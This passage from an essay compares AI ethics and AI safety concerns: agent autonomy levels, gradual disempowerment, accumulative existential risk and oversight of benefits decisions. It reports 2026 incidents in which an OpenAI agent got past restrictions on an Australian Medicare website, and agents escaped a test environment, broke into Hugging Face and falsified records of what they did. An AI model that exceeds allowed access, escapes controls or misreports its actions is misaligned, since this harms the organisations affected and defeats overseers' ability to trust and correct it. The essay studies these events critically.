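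This answer is less convincing for Britain, where officials did rank risks by seriousness and take bias off an institute's list. AlgorithmWatch's alternative would make such a ranking matter less. It is developing assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights, in which the people affected take part. An agency required to carry one out could not skip it on the grounds that biological weapons are a more serious risk. Colorado's annual impact assessments were a narrower version of the same idea. Businesses pushed to abolish them, as did the federal government, which objected to state rules on AI. Concern about extinction doesn't appear among their reasons.

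## Delegating decisions to AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The laws in Colorado and the European Union mostly deal with software that helps make one kind of decision, such as whether to give someone a loan. An AI agent makes a series of decisions in pursuit of a goal. Most recent agents combine a large language model with software that lets the model search the web, open files or run programs. A user who asks an agent to organise a conference also lets it choose the venue and decide what to do if the caterer cancels, perhaps without realising that these choices will come up.

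AI agents are a common subject for AI safety and AI ethics. Australian officials chose to average incomes, and a royal commission could later ask them why. An agent told to recover overpayments might adopt averaging itself, as one of hundreds of steps. A safety researcher would worry that the agent had found a bad way to reach its goal, while an ethicist would worry that no official had ever decided to treat people like Dana that way.

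Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and never corrects an earlier mistake, it gets all *n* steps right with probability

*r*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. This estimate is crude, because agents catch some of their own mistakes, but it shows why checking a few single steps can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

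### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethical AI team, and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The paper defines agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which roughly means software that can plan for situations that nobody can fully predict. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy. The examples here, from an imaginary benefits agency, are not in the paper.

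| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a claimant's letter |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the letter to the payments team or the fraud team |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including which tool to use | Picks a database and searches it for the claimant's employer |
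| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Checks records, writes to the employer and opens a debt case |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to estimate the claimant's income |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, equity and privacy. For some values the effects were mixed. A more autonomous agent can save its user more time, for instance, but can also make complicated errors that take longer to fix. For privacy, safety and security, they thought more autonomy only added risk. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write code that creates dangers the developers did not foresee.

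They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake.

This is close to the rule against decisions people cannot override, which Moor rejected with his example of safer driverless cars. Mitchell and colleagues consider two views. One, similar to Moor's, is that powerful AI could make up for human error and irrationality. The other is that AGI would by its nature be fully autonomous and could help end hunger. They answer that people should keep some control even over AGI, which restates their position more than it defends it. However, Moor's example depends on a safety record that no general-purpose agent has.

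A more practical difficulty is deciding which agents count as fully autonomous. Their table defines a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and runs new code, while their introduction adds that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". A programming agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed test environment meets the first definition but not the second. The danger also depends on what an agent can access. They note that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. It would not need to write any code to do so.

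### Losing influence without a takeover

An agent that obeys its owner perfectly can still contribute to a larger problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever seized power. One of those colleagues, David Krueger, and Andrew Critch had built a safety agenda around delegation in 2020.

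Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and governments working roughly in their interest. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and these systems also need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than people notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

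People can buy what they want mainly because they earn money by working. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, most of the money stops going to workers. Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI, because a firm whose staff check every investment and supplier will be slower than a rival that leaves these choices to AI. People also have less reason to learn a skill that a machine will soon have, which makes them easier to replace.

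Culture depends on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to disappear with them. This limits how harmful an ideology can become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit will weaken once AI systems write, choose and spread most stories and ideas. A destructive idea could then survive without healthy human followers. AI systems could also test ideas for their appeal much faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones.

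Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that gets its revenue from AI companies to one that gets it from oil, since a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Suppose a strike stops half of all paid work. A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 40 per cent of its income. If wages supply only 10 per cent, it loses 5 per cent and can wait for the strikers to give up. Replacing officials with software also leaves fewer people who might refuse an improper order, as Robodebt showed on a small scale.

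Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the government to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the government, can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies would spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but can't change anything important. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use.

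They conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough. They want researchers to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue. They also suggest AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. However, they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and firms that accept them will lose money to those that don't, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

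This argument centers on whether to delegate, the question critics accuse AI safety of displacing. Later work on the same danger also emphasizes people's ability to contest decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes the ability to challenge decisions among the things people must permanently lose to be disempowered. By that definition, temporary delegation is harmless if people can take the decision back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote but no longer have the expertise or standing to contest an AI's decisions, and attributes the irreversibility of disempowerment to that loss.

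### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle hard problems much better. It guesses that gradual disempowerment is roughly a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people taking extreme power.

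This objection is Moor's argument about competence on a much larger scale, and it has the same gap. Software can be aligned with its owner and still harm other people, as with Robodebt. If "aligned" means that an AI serves everyone fairly, the objection works, but it assumes that the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe is already solved.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could deal with such problems as they appear, which would be much harder in a sudden takeover. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Robodebt is evidence for both sides, because it continued long after newspapers reported the wrong debts, but courts and lawyers eventually stopped it. They could do so because people still ran the courts, which Kulveit and colleagues worry may not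 always be true.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own logic, and describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes in what people think AI is for. People may react strongly to advanced AI well before it arrives, simply because they expect it.

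He is right that the path is less certain than Kulveit and colleagues make it look. But they do discuss strikes, protests and revolutions. They argue that these would lose their force as employers and governments came to need fewer people, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop unrest before it spread. The main disagreement is probably over whether people would resist while they still had that leverage, and neither side has much evidence.

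### Kasirzadeh on sudden and accumulating risk

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said his worries were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the two kinds of worry are harder to separate than his remark suggests. She calls the usual story, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, the "decisive" hypothesis. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

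Her example is set in 2040. Propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

A simple model, which is not hers, captures the idea. Let *R* be the size of the largest shock a society could survive, *d* the amount that new harms take away from *R* each year, and *g* the amount that people repair. After *t* years,

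*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) − (*d* − *g*) × *t*.

If *R* starts at 100, and each year harms subtract 6 and repairs add 4, *R* falls to 60 after 20 years. A shock of 70, which the society could have survived at the start, would then destroy it.

Jedlička applies his criticism to Kasirzadeh too, and the model also shows why it matters. If people respond to the damage by raising repairs from 4 to 7, *R* rises instead. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but in her scenario they are never enough.

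Kasirzadeh considers two other objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted trade and travel everywhere. Such connections make a global crisis more likely, but they don't show that nobody could rebuild afterwards. The second objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that a network of regulators could watch for warning signs in different sectors, as financial regulators do. This is sensible advice, but she doesn't say how much damage should count as a warning, so it is hard to know what evidence would prove her wrong.

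Her scenario also relies on a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, and a safety researcher might call that attack alone a sudden catastrophe. The smaller harms are still important because they explain why people fail to recover.

If Kasirzadeh is right, research on surveillance or propaganda is also research on existential risk, so she wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms build up as to superintelligence. However, she doesn't claim that every social harm could contribute to a collapse. Dana's wrongful debt probably wouldn't, but she would still deserve her money back.

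### The agent incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After the website blocked some of its requests, the agent opened files that were not public and wrote others to an internal server. The Australian government said the agent had not reached anyone's medical records. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected, though nobody had confirmed this when the news came out.

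OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while it was looking for misaligned behaviour by its models. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reports of security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after discovery to the time it needed to check the facts. The government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, including whether anyone had committed a crime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra.

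In July, OpenAI had already admitted that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors had written their warning the year before. An outside investigation later found that the agents had falsified records of what they had done, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The agents already had a way to work out the test answers that people had assumed they broke in to get. In September, a week before the Medicare news, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour.

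These incidents make it hard to argue that AI safety is only about future systems. Safety researchers had long discussed machines that pursue a goal past the limits people set and hide what they are doing. Critics could fairly call much of this speculation in 2023, but by late 2026 a company and a government had been affected by such behavior.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The Medicare agent obtained some statistics and file names, apparently while trying to answer the question it had been given. A security expert with no theory of superintelligence might reasonably say both that the website was badly protected and that OpenAI should not have tested an agent on the open internet without better controls.

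The critics of 2023 could also repeat their warning that talk of powerful digital minds hides the responsibility of the people who build them. OpenAI said of the Australian case that "our models took actions we did not intend", but its staff chose the test and gave the agent access to the internet. OpenAI's safety work found the breach, but the company then took a month to tell the agency, which was a failure of accountability.

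A safety measure also hindered Hugging Face's defence against the attack. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models could do in cybersecurity, so Hugging Face could not use those models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. In 2023, Richards and colleagues had predicted a similar conflict.

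### A distraction argument in reverse

Some people in AI safety worry that attention to present harms will distract from the risk of extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, reports a long-standing fear in the field that campaigning on more popular concerns could push existential risk out of legislation altogether. The commentator Anton Leicht is among those who oppose a mass movement for this reason. He thinks a movement that tried to address everyone's concerns would drop the one that should be central.

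Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First disagrees. He thinks people will protest about jobs, surveillance and their children, and that all three concerns stem from a few unaccountable investors and executives having too much power. Gradual disempowerment makes this alliance easier, because losing a job to AI is a small version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A march against the AI race in San Francisco that March had drawn at most a couple of hundred people, so McCoy has a point about turnout.

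Leicht's worry has the same weakness as the original distraction argument. A coalition could plausibly trade away its least popular demand, and Transformer cites a 2025 poll that ranked existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI. But that ranking also means the issue had little popular support to lose.

### What agent safety does for the people affected

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to review claims. The agent searches records, writes to employers and recommends stopping payments to Dana, a claimant, and an official approves. Safety research would help most in ensuring that the agent does what the agency wants. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override agents, clear limits on what agents may do, and methods to verify that agents stay within those limits. Such controls might have prevented the Medicare breach.

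*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if an agent asks for approval too often, people start to approve its requests without thinking. An official with an hour to review 400 requests, for example, has nine seconds for each. One remedy it suggests is to make approval slightly harder, so that people stop and think. It also warns against including a person merely to take the blame, and an official with nine seconds to decide about Dana's income would be in that position.

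Holding people accountable gets harder as agents do more by themselves, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also notes. Australia's taskforce has to consider whether an intrusion that no person intended can be a crime. But the answer to Matthias's responsibility gap applies here too, because someone chose to deploy the agent.

None of this gives Dana a way to object. She isn't the agent's user, and the agent may have stayed within its limits. A record of its steps, kept for safety reasons, could serve as the audit trail Citron wanted, but only if the agency has to show it to her and someone with authority has to consider her case. Kulveit and colleagues want humanity as a whole to keep the ability to correct its institutions, and are less concerned with whether one person can appeal a decision.

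Agent safety research also does little to settle which decisions should stay with people. Mitchell and colleagues would ban software at a certain level of autonomy, but their scale measures how much freedom the software has, not how serious its decisions are. COMPAS only produced a score and Robodebt applied a fixed formula, so both fall far below that level. California's ban on dismissals by AI alone is instead based on the decision being made, and it protects workers however little autonomy the software has.
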